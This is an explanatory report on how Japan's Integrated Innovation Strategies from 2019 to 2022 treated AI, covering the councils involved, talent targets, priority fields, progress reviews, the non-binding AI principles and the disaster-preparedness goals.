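# AI in Japan's Integrated Innovation Strategies, 2019 to 2023

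## How the yearly strategy works, and what the 2019 edition set out

The Integrated Innovation Strategy is the Japanese government's yearly statement of policy on science, technology and innovation. The cabinet adopted the first in June 2018 and has adopted a new edition each year since. From 2019 to 2023, the AI passages drew on the AI Strategy, a longer and more detailed plan that a council of ministers first adopted in June 2019 and later revised several times. In these passages, the cabinet sets goals for AI, plans how to train people to use it, and takes a position on ethics, risk and rules.

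### Plans, councils and what they bind

Each yearly edition carries out the Basic Plan, a five-year plan for science and technology that the cabinet also adopts. In the fifth Basic Plan, which began in 2016, the government introduced Society 5.0, its name for a human-centred society that joins digital and physical systems to meet social needs. It also set a goal for public and private research spending to total at least 4% of GDP. Part I of *統合イノベーション戦略 2019* (2019), published by Japan's Cabinet Office, contains the cabinet's analysis of what had changed at home and abroad since the year before. Part II reviews the 2018 goals field by field and adds new measures where the cabinet thought them necessary.

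Two councils do the preparatory work. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), under the prime minister, brings ministers together with outside experts. CSTI's *第４３回総合科学技術・イノベーション会議 議事要旨* (2019), the minutes of its meeting on 18 April 2019, shows that Shinzo Abe, then prime minister, met with ministers or their deputies and seven expert members, some from universities and research institutes and others from companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. The meeting covered AI education and the start of work on the sixth Basic Plan in 28 minutes, so the members could have done little more than comment on papers officials had already written.

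The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (the Promotion Council) consists of ministers and is chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. The government created it in July 2018 to coordinate CSTI with the separate headquarters for information technology, intellectual property, health, space and the oceans. The Promotion Council decides the AI Strategy, and it settled *AI Strategy 2019* on 11 June 2019. CSTI discussed that year's edition of the Integrated Innovation Strategy on 19 June, when Abe announced that it had been finalized, according to *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation* (2019), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. The cabinet adopted the edition on 21 June.

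A cabinet decision binds the ministers who take it, because Article 66 of the constitution makes the cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet, Japan's parliament. The Cabinet Secretariat collected the government's Diet answers on this responsibility in *「閣内不一致」（閣内不統一）に関する国会答弁について*. In one answer from 2001, an official of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal adviser, explained that ministers may voice personal views as politicians but follow the cabinet's policy as ministers. Ministries therefore have to carry out what an edition of the strategy assigns to them. In the AI chapter of the 2019 edition, every measure ends with the names of the bodies responsible.

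Companies and citizens have no such duty, and the Diet would have to pass a law to create one. The government can still influence them with funding. In 2019, for instance, the cabinet planned to steer operating grants and private-school subsidies towards universities that included AI in their curricula.

The Promotion Council alone adopted the AI Strategy, so the strategy gets its cabinet standing from the yearly Integrated Innovation Strategy. In the 2019 edition, the cabinet made this link in a single sentence, which told all ministries and agencies to carry out the chapter's measures in line with the AI Strategy.

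Ichikawa (2025), in a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, attributes the repeated revisions of the AI Strategy to a structural weakness in the government. Only the communications and industry ministries have any expertise in AI, and they have little. The Cabinet Office, which has the central role in drafting strategy for the whole government, borrows its staff for short terms, mostly from those two ministries. This may well explain why the strategy changed direction between versions. It is a weaker explanation for the revisions themselves, because the Promotion Council had planned regular reviews from the start.

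### Four aims, and a late start

In March 2017, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy Council, a government body, drew up Japan's first AI plan of this kind, consisting of a technology strategy and a roadmap for industry. The plan's priority areas were productivity, health and care, mobility, and information security. In the 2018 edition of the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the cabinet set three goals for AI: a base for training people, strategic development of the technology, and a set of principles for human-centric AI. An action plan with deadlines followed that August.

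In the four-page AI chapter of the 2019 edition, the cabinet wrote that Japan trailed the United States and China in research papers, business use, training, the linking of data and support for start-ups. Ten days earlier, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) had stated that "it is hard to argue that Japan possesses adequate competitiveness" in AI. Both texts also include a more hopeful view, attributed only to "some", that the large platform companies have not yet collected the data generated at physical sites of work, so competition over those data is still open.

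Much of the plan depends on that opinion. The cabinet started from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and derived four aims from them. These aims match those of the AI Strategy almost word for word. The government added a fifth aim, on crises, in a later revision.

Japan aimed to train more people suited to the AI era, relative to its population, than any other country, and to attract talent from abroad.

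The aim for industry was to lead the world in applying AI to "real-world industry", the Promotion Council's term for medicine, agriculture, logistics, manufacturing equipment and other fields that create value through contact with people, nature and hardware. The council left online shopping and social networks for later study. This approach assumed that Japan could avoid competing where American and Chinese firms were strongest. It works only if their lead in online data and computing does not carry over to hospitals and factories, and neither the council nor the cabinet argued that it would not.

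To show how large a change it had in mind, the council calculated that Japan would need nominal productivity growth of more than 6% every year for about ten years to catch up with other major economies. In 2017 an hour of work in Japan produced $47.5 of output, against $72.0 in the United States, $69.8 in Germany and $67.8 in France, after adjustment for price levels. Growth of a little over 4% a year would be enough to reach the 2017 American level in ten years, so the council's figure presumably allows for growth in the other countries too. The council offered the calculation as a reference, not a target, and the cabinet left it out of the AI chapter.

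The technology aim was to establish technologies, and the means of running them, for a "sustainable society that incorporates diversity". The Promotion Council had in mind what it called inclusion technology, which would help women, older people, foreigners and others take a full part in society. It conceded that the concept was not yet well established.

The council wanted Japan to lead in building international networks for research, education and social infrastructure. It sought closer work with North America, Europe, Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa, and planned to invite about 100 leading AI researchers to Japan each year.

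### The talent targets

In the cabinet's chapter, only the aim for people included numbers. The cabinet called mathematics, data science and AI the "reading, writing and abacus" of a digital society, and set yearly targets with 2025 in mind. The table lists these targets, one more figure from the AI Strategy, and the reasoning the Promotion Council gave in its footnotes.

| Group | Target per year | In the cabinet's AI chapter? | Basis of the number |
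|---|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates with basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI | about 1 million | Yes | All graduates |
| University and technical-college students with introductory competence | about 500,000 | No, only in the AI Strategy | All graduates, in every subject |
| People able to apply data science and AI in their own field | about 250,000 | Yes | About 160,000 students in science, engineering, agriculture and medicine, plus 30% of the 370,000 in the humanities and social sciences |
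| Experts able to create innovations with AI | about 2,000, including about 100 of the top class | Yes | About 6,000 companies with capital of 1 billion yen or more; about 500 industries for the top class |
| Working adults retrained | about 1 million | Yes | A quarter of a workforce of 60 million over ten years, less 5 million new graduates |

These are rough estimates. The two groups of students behind the 250,000 figure add up to about 270,000. The expert target amounts to one new expert a year for every three large companies, and one top-class expert for every five industries. The footnotes contain no estimate of how many such people employers wanted or how many teachers could train them. The rows also overlap, since the 250,000 are to come from the 500,000, and most of those students will already have been counted as high-school graduates.

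The figure of 500,000 had circulated for months before the cabinet met. Abe used it at the CSTI meeting in April. In June the science and technology minister, Takuya Hirai (平井, 2019), in *ＡＩ戦略 2019（案）*, gave it its own tier in the pyramid of targets that summarised the draft AI Strategy. The cabinet's chapter mentions the same students without a number, in a measure that told the education ministry to make sure all of them could take a certified beginners' course. The cabinet therefore promised every student the opportunity to learn, whereas the Promotion Council wanted every student to acquire the competence. The 500,000 was not one of the cabinet's own targets, but ministries still had to work towards it because the cabinet had told them to follow the AI Strategy.

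Most of the measures concerned schools and universities. The education ministry was to prepare training material for teachers of "Information I", a course that all high-school pupils would take from 2022, and to persuade many more universities to test applicants on it. Schools were to recruit people with computing skills from outside teaching, at least one for every four primary and junior high schools by 2022 and one for every high school by 2024. Each pupil was eventually to have a computer or tablet. For universities, the cabinet planned double degrees in AI and another subject, and a system of government certificates for good courses.

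CSTI's expert members had supported the programme in April but worried about what it would teach. Motoko Kotani, a mathematician at Tohoku University, warned that know-how crammed into students would soon be out of date, and wanted AI education to be based on mathematical and logical thinking. Hiromichi Shinohara, the chairman of NTT, argued that skill with AI tools was of little use without reading comprehension and the ability to follow cause and effect. The AI Strategy includes a goal on liberal arts education, including the critical thinking needed to avoid taking AI output at face value. However, the cabinet's targets are numbers of people, so they don't measure whether the training met Kotani's or Shinohara's standard.

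### Five fields and a research network

For social implementation, the standard translation of a Japanese term for the practical use of research results, the cabinet chose five priority fields:

- health, medical care and long-term care
- agriculture
- national resilience, meaning infrastructure and disaster prevention
- transport infrastructure and logistics
- regional revitalisation, chiefly through smart cities

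The cabinet wanted Japan to use AI in these fields ahead of the rest of the world. Health and transport carried over from the 2017 strategy. Agriculture, resilience and the regions were new priority areas that suit a country with an ageing population, shrinking rural communities and frequent natural disasters. The measures in the AI chapter were mostly about data. The cabinet wanted a shared data infrastructure for health and care, and another for land and transport that would reproduce real-world events in digital form. It also wanted a group of experts to design common system architectures, on the model of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The AI chapter has no separate measures for agriculture or smart cities, but the cabinet covered both elsewhere in the edition.

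The plan for research was based on the AI Strategy's assessment that basic, general-purpose and applied research had developed separately in Japan, with few projects combining them. Three public institutes held most of the strength in AI. RIKEN, a natural sciences institute, worked on theory. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology worked on language processing, translation and models of the brain, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) helped companies apply research results. The cabinet called for a thorough reform of the three institutes' AI centres and for an "AI R&D Network" around them, open to universities and other public institutes, with its secretariat at AIST.

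The network was to exchange information, arrange joint research and support young researchers, and to admit overseas members from fiscal year 2020. These plans were modest compared with the ambition of making Japan a place that researchers around the world would choose. The government moved quickly, however. According to November slides from Japan's Cabinet Office, *「ＡＩ戦略 2019」の概要と取組状況* (2019), a steering committee for AI had first met on 21 October, and the network was due to start work before the end of the year.

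### One measure on ethics

The only measure listed under ethics was to build a multilateral framework for the AI principles. The cabinet assigned this task to seven bodies: the Cabinet Office's science and technology staff, the Personal Information Protection Commission, and the ministries for communications, foreign affairs, education, health and industry.

The principles are those of Japan's Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which the Promotion Council had adopted in March 2019. There are seven:

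1. **Human-centric:** AI should extend human abilities, and people decide for themselves how to use it.
2. **Education and literacy:** everyone should have equal access to the education that AI demands.
3. **Privacy protection:** the use of personal data must not infringe freedom, dignity or equality.
4. **Ensuring security:** society should balance the benefits of AI against its risks.
5. **Fair competition:** no one should use a dominant position to collect data unfairly.
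6. **Fairness, accountability and transparency:** AI should not lead to unjust discrimination, and people should receive suitable explanations.
7. **Innovation:** the government should make data easier to use and reform rules that stand in the way.

The principles are not binding. They address society at large, and above all the legislature and the administration, while a companion set addresses developers and operators. *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, describes them as what each stakeholder "should keep in mind". Their firmest wording, that AI "must not infringe upon the fundamental human rights" in the constitution and international standards, refers to rights that already existed. In *AI Strategy 2019*, the Promotion Council called it "necessary" for the private sector to comply with the principles, but it set no penalty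 and named no one to check compliance.

In Part I of the edition, the cabinet listed state surveillance, cyberattacks, loss of privacy and growing prejudice as harms of disorderly digitalisation. It also noted public concern about the effect of AI and other new technologies on jobs, discrimination and armed conflict. It responded in two ways, neither of which was domestic regulation. One was technical work, which included a plan for the industry ministry to propose an international standard for the quality of AI and the data behind it. The cabinet listed this measure under social implementation, not ethics. In June, Hirai had illustrated the problem with a recruitment system that makes poor decisions because it learns from a company's past hires, most of them men. The AI Strategy also included research on explaining the output of AI and removing bias from it, with a target date of 2025.

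The other response was diplomatic. Japan held the 2019 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, and the cabinet reported in its chapter on international networks that Japan had been using the G20 to win understanding for its own AI principles. In May the OECD adopted a recommendation on AI, and in June the G20 adopted AI principles of its own, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Trade and digital economy ministers reached the June agreement. The Promotion Council's account of it centres on "human-centric" AI, an idea that also appears in the title of Japan's principles.

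A shared text already existed by 21 June, and the multilateral framework was meant as the next step. The Promotion Council set a deadline of fiscal year 2021 for the framework and wanted it to help prevent "ethics dumping", the practice of moving unethical research to countries with loose rules. The council also aimed to establish the seven principles in Japanese society by fiscal year 2020, but the cabinet left this goal out of its chapter. Neither body specified which countries should join the framework or whether it would bind them.

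## The 2020 and 2021 editions: following up the 2019 plan

### The same targets in a pandemic year

The cabinet adopted the next edition, *統合イノベーション戦略 2020* (内閣府 [Cabinet Office], 2020), on 17 July 2020, a few months after Japan's first state of emergency over Covid-19. The AI chapter grew from four pages to five, but the cabinet kept the three values, four aims and every talent figure from 2019. It again left the target of 500,000 students to the AI Strategy.

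The main change to the goals was the addition of manufacturing as a sixth priority field. The measures for it included AI that captures skilled workers' know-how before they retire, and support for small manufacturers that invest in new equipment or share data. Manufacturing fits the 2019 plan to compete in "real-world industry", so one might have expected it on the first list.

One part of the edition was devoted to the pandemic. The cabinet wrote that slow digitalisation had made it harder to contain infection while keeping businesses and society running. It cited a ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, that put Japan 23rd of 63 countries for digital competitiveness and gave it weak marks for using big data and for companies' ability to adapt. The cabinet called for moving as much economic and social activity as possible online, and compared the effort to moving the capital.

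The AI chapter does not mention the pandemic. A one-page official summary, 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略2020（概要）* (2020), links the two by listing AI among the tools for keeping research going remotely. The chapter's most closely related measures concern schools. Besides the device already planned for each pupil, the cabinet wanted fibre-optic connections for schools that lacked them and common standards for pupils' learning records.

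### Counting measures

The cabinet based its 2020 chapter partly on the first follow-up of the AI Strategy, compiled in June 2020 by the AI Strategy Implementation Council, which is responsible for reviewing the strategy. The draft of 22 June, published by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, described the first year's progress as "broadly on schedule". Ministries had started 218 of the strategy's 221 measures. A year later, 内閣府's *「ＡＩ戦略2019」の進捗状況及び「ＡＩ戦略2021」への見直し、並びに新ＡＩ戦略の策定について* (2021) gave ministers the same kind of count. Its table covers only measures with a deadline in the fiscal year concerned, which runs from April to March.

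| Area | Due in fiscal 2019 | On schedule | Due in fiscal 2020 | On schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 31 | 27 (87%) | 63 | 58 (92%) |
| Research and development | 16 | 11 (69%) | 35 | 33 (94%) |
| Social implementation | 26 | 24 (92%) | 44 | 43 (98%) |
| Data infrastructure | 9 | 8 (89%) | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Digital government and small firms | 3 | 3 (100%) | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Ethics and other | 4 | 4 (100%) | 7 | 5 (71%) |
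| Total | 89 | 77 (87%) | 171 | 154 (90%) |

These percentages show whether ministries did what they had planned, which is a much easier test than whether Japan was becoming better at AI. A planned measure could be a report, a committee or a trial. In the first year, the government set up the AI research network, which 109 institutions had joined by June 2020, and started smart-farming trials at 69 sites. Few results went beyond this kind of activity. One was that 35% of the organisations managing roads, bridges and similar facilities had adopted new inspection technology, against a 2020 target of 20%.

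The totals also don't show the decline in digital government and data infrastructure, the two areas where the pandemic had exposed the most serious problems. The numbers in both areas are small, and four late measures account for the whole decline in digital government.

The implementation council's comments were more critical than its overall verdict. It found that many measures meant for all students or all citizens were too small. Retraining gave adults too little help when they looked for work, because employers made little use of the results. Research institutes needed to do more of their administration in English to recruit abroad. Trouble with applications for pandemic cash payments had shown how poorly public data systems worked together. The council also wanted more work on protecting AI systems themselves from cyberattack.

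For the second year it added measures in response to Covid-19. Schools that wanted distance teaching were to get it early. RIKEN had begun using its Fugaku supercomputer for work on the disease a year ahead of schedule. Other projects included robots to deliver goods without human contact and an AI avatar to help answer questions about infection.

### A new Basic Plan and a familiar AI Strategy

Most chapters of the 2020 edition were ordered by stage, from the sources of knowledge through research and practical use to international work. Two others covered technologies and fields of application. AI came first among the technologies, ahead of biotechnology, quantum technology and materials.

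The cabinet adopted the sixth Basic Plan on 26 March 2021. It was the first plan since the Diet widened the underlying law in 2020 to cover innovation and the humanities, and the 2021 edition was the first yearly strategy under it. The plan starts from the goals of science policy, which an overview from the agriculture ministry (農林水産省) puts under three headings: a sustainable and resilient society that keeps people safe, stronger research, and education that lets people pursue their own well-being and take on challenges. AI comes first in a separate list of fields. This new structure gave AI two roles, as a field with its own strategy and as a means to all three goals.

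The 2021 edition and the new AI Strategy went through government together, as their predecessors had in 2019. Minutes published by the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation show that the Promotion Council met on 11 June 2021 with the edition first on its agenda. The Promotion Council settled the AI Strategy, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *ＡＩ戦略 2021* (2021), the same day. The cabinet adopted the edition on 18 June.

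AI Strategy 2021, subtitled "AI Strategy 2019 follow-up", kept the 2019 goals and added one on pandemics and disasters. 内閣府's *AI戦略2021の大目標と具体目標の一覧* (2022), a summary from the following January, lists no other difference from 2019. The Promotion Council marked each measure as continuing, updated or new, and reprinted much of its 2019 introduction. It also kept all the talent targets, their explanatory footnotes and the productivity calculation, which still used figures from 2017.

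Other measures were also new. The council conceded that national ministries and agencies were making little use of AI, and planned guidelines for them by March 2022. It wanted trial AI courses for civil servants, and would consider extending them to all staff within three years. It worried that growing data traffic would raise data centres' power consumption and emissions, and added projects on energy-saving AI. To pay for new research, it proposed judging existing projects strictly and keeping only those that produced results.

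The council also noted that Google's BERT had led on many tests of language understanding, and that GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI, produced text that seemed to be written by a person. Its plans for Japan were narrower. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology was to concentrate on translation and have simultaneous interpreting ready for the 2025 world exposition in Osaka. AIST was to expand its computing resources and adapt transformers, the type of neural network behind these models, to tasks such as reading medical images. In an annex, the council set fiscal 2030 as the date for systems that answer questions from large amounts of text, and for systems that can chat and brainstorm with users, which ChatGPT could already do when OpenAI released it in November 2022.

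The council considered the 2021 document insufficient. Although 90% of measures were on schedule, it wrote that people could not yet fully feel their effects in skills, competitiveness, inclusion or research. It therefore planned an entirely new strategy, centred on social implementation, by the end of 2021, but this did not appear until 2022.

### Certified courses and trained people

The government's main instrument for the university targets was a system for certifying courses in mathematics, data science and AI. It works in five steps:

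1. A consortium of universities draws up a model curriculum, as a guide to what a course at that level should teach. The beginners' version was ready by June 2020.
2. A university or technical college sets up a course that counts towards graduation, and applies to have it certified. Applications for the beginners' level opened in March 2021.
3. A panel of specialists in the subject and in university teaching examines the application.
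4. The government certifies the courses that the panel finds good enough. The Promotion Council expected the first certificates by July 2021.
5. Ministries and employers encourage universities to offer the courses and students to take them. Companies can declare their support on a public website, and the council wanted job application forms to include a space for certified courses.

A second, applied level, for students who use AI in their own subject, was to follow the same route from March 2022. The beginners' level serves the target of 500,000 students a year, and the applied level the target of 250,000.

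The certificate is awarded to the course, and employers cannot tell from it how many students passed. A university may offer a place to every student while only a few enrol, and some of those may drop out. This matters most for the target of 500,000, which covers every graduate in the country. If the course is optional, the target will almost certainly be missed even if every university has a certificate. The council seems to have recognised this problem, since it called for clearer reasons for students to take the courses.

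The 2019 plan's education measures were about providing places on courses. By fiscal 2022, the ministries were to ensure that all students could take a good beginners' course, and that about 250,000 a year could study AI at the applied level before graduating. The ministries could complete both measures on time even if no student finished a course. The 92% score for education in fiscal 2020 therefore does not measure how many students completed one. Officials could hardly have counted them, because the government had not yet certified any courses when they calculated the score.

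The other talent targets raise similar problems:

- **High-school graduates:** This target is the easiest to reach on paper. The first pupils to take "Information I" as a compulsory course would graduate in March 2025. From then on, nearly all graduates would have taken it, whatever they had learned from it. Teaching conditions were uneven. By June 2021 the supply of devices to primary and junior high schools was almost on schedule, but the council was still asking for urgent action on devices and qualified teachers in high schools.
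- **Working adults:** The detailed goal was to offer about 1 million adults a year the *opportunity* to learn. One of the main measures was to have 150 government-approved courses in digital skills by fiscal 2022. If those courses alone had to serve the target, each would need more than 6,000 learners a year. The council counted on universities and job training as well, but gave no breakdown.
- **Experts:** One of the few headcounts in the 2021 measures is a plan for selected universities to train about 40 people to develop AI for health care. That is 2% of the yearly target of 2,000.

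The Promotion Council reported in 2021 that universities were founding faculties and departments of data science and AI, and making courses compulsory for students in the humanities as well as the sciences. A compulsory course is better evidence of change than a certificate, because students have to enrol in it. In a draft of AI Strategy 2022, the Cabinet Office went further and judged that the aims for education were "being achieved", pointing to the wide adoption of AI and data science in schools and company training. The same draft repeats the 2021 admission that the effects were not yet fully felt. Its optimistic judgement is about how widely the subjects are taught. To know whether Japan met the targets of 500,000 and 250,000, the government would have to count the students who complete each level, and count each student only once.

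### Regulation enters the list

In 2019 the cabinet's only measure on ethics was the plan for a multilateral framework. In the first of its two measures in 2020, it told ministries to lead discussion on putting the AI principles into practice, under a framework that it described as already built but did not name. A year later the Promotion Council still listed building such a framework, including steps against "ethics dumping", as a task for fiscal 2021. The cabinet may have meant the G20 principles, which G20 leaders had attached to their Osaka declaration, but those fell short of what the council had planned.

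In the second measure, the cabinet asked the Cabinet Office and the communications and industry ministries to consider how Japan should govern AI, and named regulation, standards, guidelines and audits as options. This put domestic regulation on the cabinet's AI agenda for the first time since the 2019 strategy. The stated purposes were to strengthen industry and make the public more willing to accept AI. The cabinet presented safeguards largely as a condition for wider use, writing that the spread of AI would depend on how Japan ensured fairness, transparency and explainability.

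The implementation council had already said in June 2020 that building mechanisms to make the principles effective was an important task. Until then, ministries had relied on guidance, such as the communications ministry's 2019 guidelines on using AI and the agriculture ministry's 2020 guidelines for contracts on farm data.

International work moved faster. Japan was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, which began on 15 June 2020 and brings together governments, international bodies, companies and experts to promote "responsible AI". The other founders included the rest of the G7, Australia, India, South Korea and Singapore. The partnership set up working groups on five themes, and it gave Japan influence over shared ideas but no means of enforcing them. The 2020 edition's AI chapter, adopted a month after the launch, does not mention the partnership. In AI Strategy 2021, the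 council featured it prominently and told the communications and industry ministries to take the initiative in it.

By then Europe was considering binding law. The Promotion Council noted that the European Parliament had adopted a text on civil liability for AI in October 2020, and concluded that Japan should work with other countries so that such developments did not "excessively" restrict its own economy and society. The council did not mention the European Union's much broader proposal for rules on the use of AI in its ethics chapter. Three days later NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research, cited that proposal in its *人工知能（AI）技術分野における大局的な研究開発のアクションプラン* (2021) as a sign that governments were becoming more active in regulating AI.

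The council neither called for binding rules in Japan nor ruled them out. The implementation council had scheduled the governance review for fiscal 2020, and the Promotion Council carried it over to fiscal 2021 in almost the same words. It did the same with the goal of establishing the seven principles in Japanese society. Its firmest new commitment on ethics was that the planned guidelines for ministries' and agencies' own use of AI would cover transparency and fairness.

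## The 2022 edition: putting AI to use and preparing for disasters

The cabinet adopted 内閣府's *統合イノベーション戦略2022* (2022) in June 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The strategy said that the invasion had made Japan's security environment harsher and that the nation's fate was coming to depend on science and technology. It also acknowledged that Japan still outperformed its competitors in technology but fell behind them in putting it to use, and presented new strategies for AI and quantum technology as part of the solution.

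The AI passage in chapter 1 is less than a page long, while the AI chapter of the 2020 edition was five pages long. Chapter 2 follows the order of the Basic Plan and reports what ministries have done and will do next. AI is the first of eight fields there, but its section is at most two pages long in 総合科学技術・イノベーション会議's *統合イノベーション戦略 2022* (2022), the draft that CSTI took up on 2 June. The cabinet told ministries to work from AI Strategy 2022, which the Promotion Council had adopted on 22 April, so much of the detail is in that document.

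### Why the AI Strategy changed again

The Promotion Council put more weight on social implementation in its new strategy, available in English as the Cabinet Office's *AI Strategy 2022* (2022). Its main reason, given at the start of the strategy, was that people still could not fully feel the benefits of the measures, although education reform was taking hold. The council had already admitted this problem in 2021.

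*ＡＩ戦略2022の概要* (2022), an overview of the strategy by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), added developments abroad to the reasons for the strategy. The European Union had proposed rules in April 2021 that sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with fines of up to 30 million euros. China was speeding up its military's use of AI. The United States was rethinking its AI policy around national security, and the overview cites a figure of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI by 2026. In Japan, the pandemic had changed how people worked, and the government had set up a Digital Agency.

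Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, attributes the repeated revisions to a shortage of AI expertise, and some evidence fits this view. Ichikawa lists a different advisory council for each of the 2017, 2019 and 2022 strategies, and writes that the first strategy went wrong because of inconsistent arrangements within the government. The new goals in the 2022 strategy are also vague, with no numbers or deadlines.

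The overview's list of main measures is harder to interpret. The Cabinet Office's own science and technology staff lead only one of its 33 different projects, as one would expect from an office that collects other ministries' plans. However, the communications and industry ministries, the only two that Ichikawa credits with AI expertise, together lead just 13. The education and land ministries lead five each. The count doesn't refute Ichikawa, since institutes and universities do the technical work and a ministry can therefore run a project without much expertise of its own.

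The timing supports the government's account, because the Promotion Council had been planning a new strategy since June 2021. The strategy was also less new than its title suggests, because the council kept the four aims of 2019 and the talent targets. Scarce expertise is probably a better explanation for the vague new goals than for the number of revisions.

### Five lines of work

The cabinet made deep learning a priority in the strategy's AI passage because it is widely used to recognise images and process language. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to find patterns in data. The cabinet wanted companies to use it, and it set out five lines of work. The table shows the problem officials saw in each, with examples from the overview of the AI Strategy.

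| Line of work | Problem | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Users expect very high quality and cannot check how AI reaches its results | Research on explainable AI; improved guidelines on the quality of machine learning |
| Data | Each field has plenty of data but uses them less well than other countries do | A study of whether public health and care databases are useful for developing AI |
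| People and rules for handling data | Specialists are scarce, and there are limits on sharing data and technical information | Training for young specialists at AIST; better conditions for using patient data in medical devices |
| Use in government | Many ministries have not fully adopted AI | A national tool to help child guidance centres judge how urgent a case is |
| Fields where Japan is strong | Worldwide competition in AI is fierce | Analysis of whole genomes to find targets for new drugs |

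The Promotion Council thought that mistaken beliefs were hindering companies' use of AI. It argued that AI mostly helps people with their work, and that companies that expect it to replace workers will find few uses for it. It also said that managers could learn what AI does from business cases, even without engineers of their own, and that a company didn't need a huge stock of data to start. The company could launch a service, collect data from its users, use the data to improve the AI, and so attract more use. The council called this cycle a loop and considered it more important than the initial data.

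The council told companies that buying existing AI could work as well as developing it. This is sensible advice for a small firm, but how it would make Japan a leader is less clear. The council also told government agencies to make active use of products already on the market, and wrote that large American and Chinese companies led the internet business. Following its advice could therefore increase Japan's dependence on foreign suppliers, a risk the council did not discuss.

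As in 2019, the council hoped Japan could catch up in a "second round" of digital transformation, where digital and physical systems meet. It believed the United States had won the first round, in cyberspace, but that Japan had strengths in the second. The council named drug discovery and materials science, and added food, tourism and anime. It also listed seven national challenges for AI, which were the six priority fields of the 2020 edition and national security. The defence ministry was to study how AI could help defend the country.

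### From the "non-everyday" to imminent crises

The objective of preparing for crises dates from the June 2021 follow-up, in which the Promotion Council placed a "strategic objective 0" ahead of the four existing objectives. In a January 2022 summary, the Cabinet Office called it "response to the non-everyday". Japan was to build the organisation and technology to protect lives and property as far as possible in pandemics and large disasters. The council set specific targets for this objective in the 2022 strategy.

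The wording changed between versions. In an early draft, 内閣府's *ＡＩ戦略 2022（素案）*, officials kept the "non-everyday" label but warned in alarming terms that they expected an earthquake along the Nankai Trough, off Japan's Pacific coast, in the 2030s, and that only a few years remained. A later Japanese version, 内閣府's *ＡＩ戦略 2022*, uses both the old label and a new one, "imminent crises". The English translation uses only the new label and gives no date for the earthquake.

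The crises are earthquakes under Tokyo and along the Nankai Trough, volcanic eruptions, including one of Mount Fuji, heavier and more frequent rainstorms, and pandemics. The cabinet named all except pandemics in its AI passage. None of the 33 main measures deals specifically with infectious disease either, although Covid-19 was one reason for the aim.

The council's main tool for disasters at home was the digital twin, a computer model of a real place or system. The council described in a footnote how one might work. Sensors and other sources would supply current information during a disaster. Models would then simulate the weather and terrain, predict landslides and broken riverbanks, and estimate where people were. Other models would cover rescue work, evacuation sites, food supplies, and damage to power, water and roads. The models would share their results, so that officials could spot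 bottlenecks and see the likely effects of a decision before making it.

Such a system would need communications and electricity that survive the disaster, as well as digital records. The council complained of "problems before AI": an "unbelievable delay" in digitisation, unclear ownership of data, and information still passed on paper.

Part of the plan was older work, now presented as disaster preparation. The cabinet had already called in 2019 for a data infrastructure that would digitally reproduce events in land and transport. The plan now described the land ministry's data platform and 3D city models as digital twins for disaster response. The education ministry's research on forecasting weather, ground motion, floods and landslides was more directly about disasters.

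The council interpreted "crisis" very broadly. To keep supply chains running, it wanted Japanese companies to expand abroad and proposed a "data economic zone" that would link Japan's data systems with those of other countries, such as India. The related measure in the overview was a digital food supply chain to support farm exports. For planetary crises, the council proposed using AI for sustainability, including analyzing satellite data on greenhouse gases, making farming less harmful to the environment, and making biodiversity visible. These projects may well be useful, but they have little to do with protecting people in an earthquake.

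None of the targets has a number or a date. One is to build digital twins "as the foundation for AI utilization". Reviewers could later count the projects that ministries had started, but they could not use these targets to judge whether people had become safer.

### Responsible AI as a research task

The cabinet mentioned "responsible AI" alongside digital twins as part of preparing for crises. The council reasoned that a society that runs its infrastructure on AI is more vulnerable when those systems fail or are attacked. It wanted progress in explainable AI, which helps people understand how a system reached a result, and in federated learning, which trains a model on separate sets of data without gathering them in one place. It also expected safe, high-quality AI to give Japanese companies a competitive advantage.

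The overview lists seven measures for resilient and responsible AI. Six are research or technology development, including forecasting weather and floods and using AI in materials science, which has no obvious connection with responsibility. The seventh, which is the closest to a rule, was for the industry ministry to improve its guidelines on the quality of machine learning and build a testbed for measuring it. The council also expected companies to consider ethics when designing AI and to carry out audits, but the overview lists no measure for either.

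In 2020 the cabinet had asked ministries to consider regulation, standards, guidelines and audits. According to Ichikawa, the industry ministry leaned towards non-binding guidelines in a 2021 report and issued them in January 2022. This confirmed what Ichikawa calls Japan's "soft-law approach", in which the government publishes guidance and companies follow it voluntarily. The Promotion Council did not reconsider this approach in April. Its ethics chapter has a single goal, to spread the seven principles of 2019 and establish international cooperation. Much as it had in 2021, the council wanted to work on standards with like-minded countries so that foreign developments would not "unduly" restrict Japan. Japan was also to chair the Global Partnership on AI for a year from the end of 2022.

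Ichikawa calculated that 2.5% of the sentences in AI Strategy 2022 concern governance, compared with 24% in Britain's 2021 strategy, 26% on the US government's AI website and 65% in the European Union's 2020 white paper. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the European paper was largely about options for regulation and Japan's guidelines were in separate documents. But Britain's document was also a national strategy, and its share was almost ten times Japan's.

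### Coordination with economic security

The cabinet's AI passage adds a sentence on economic security, the policy of protecting a country's supplies and key technologies from foreign pressure. AI work related to economic security was about to begin, so the government would coordinate related measures to set priorities effectively as a whole.

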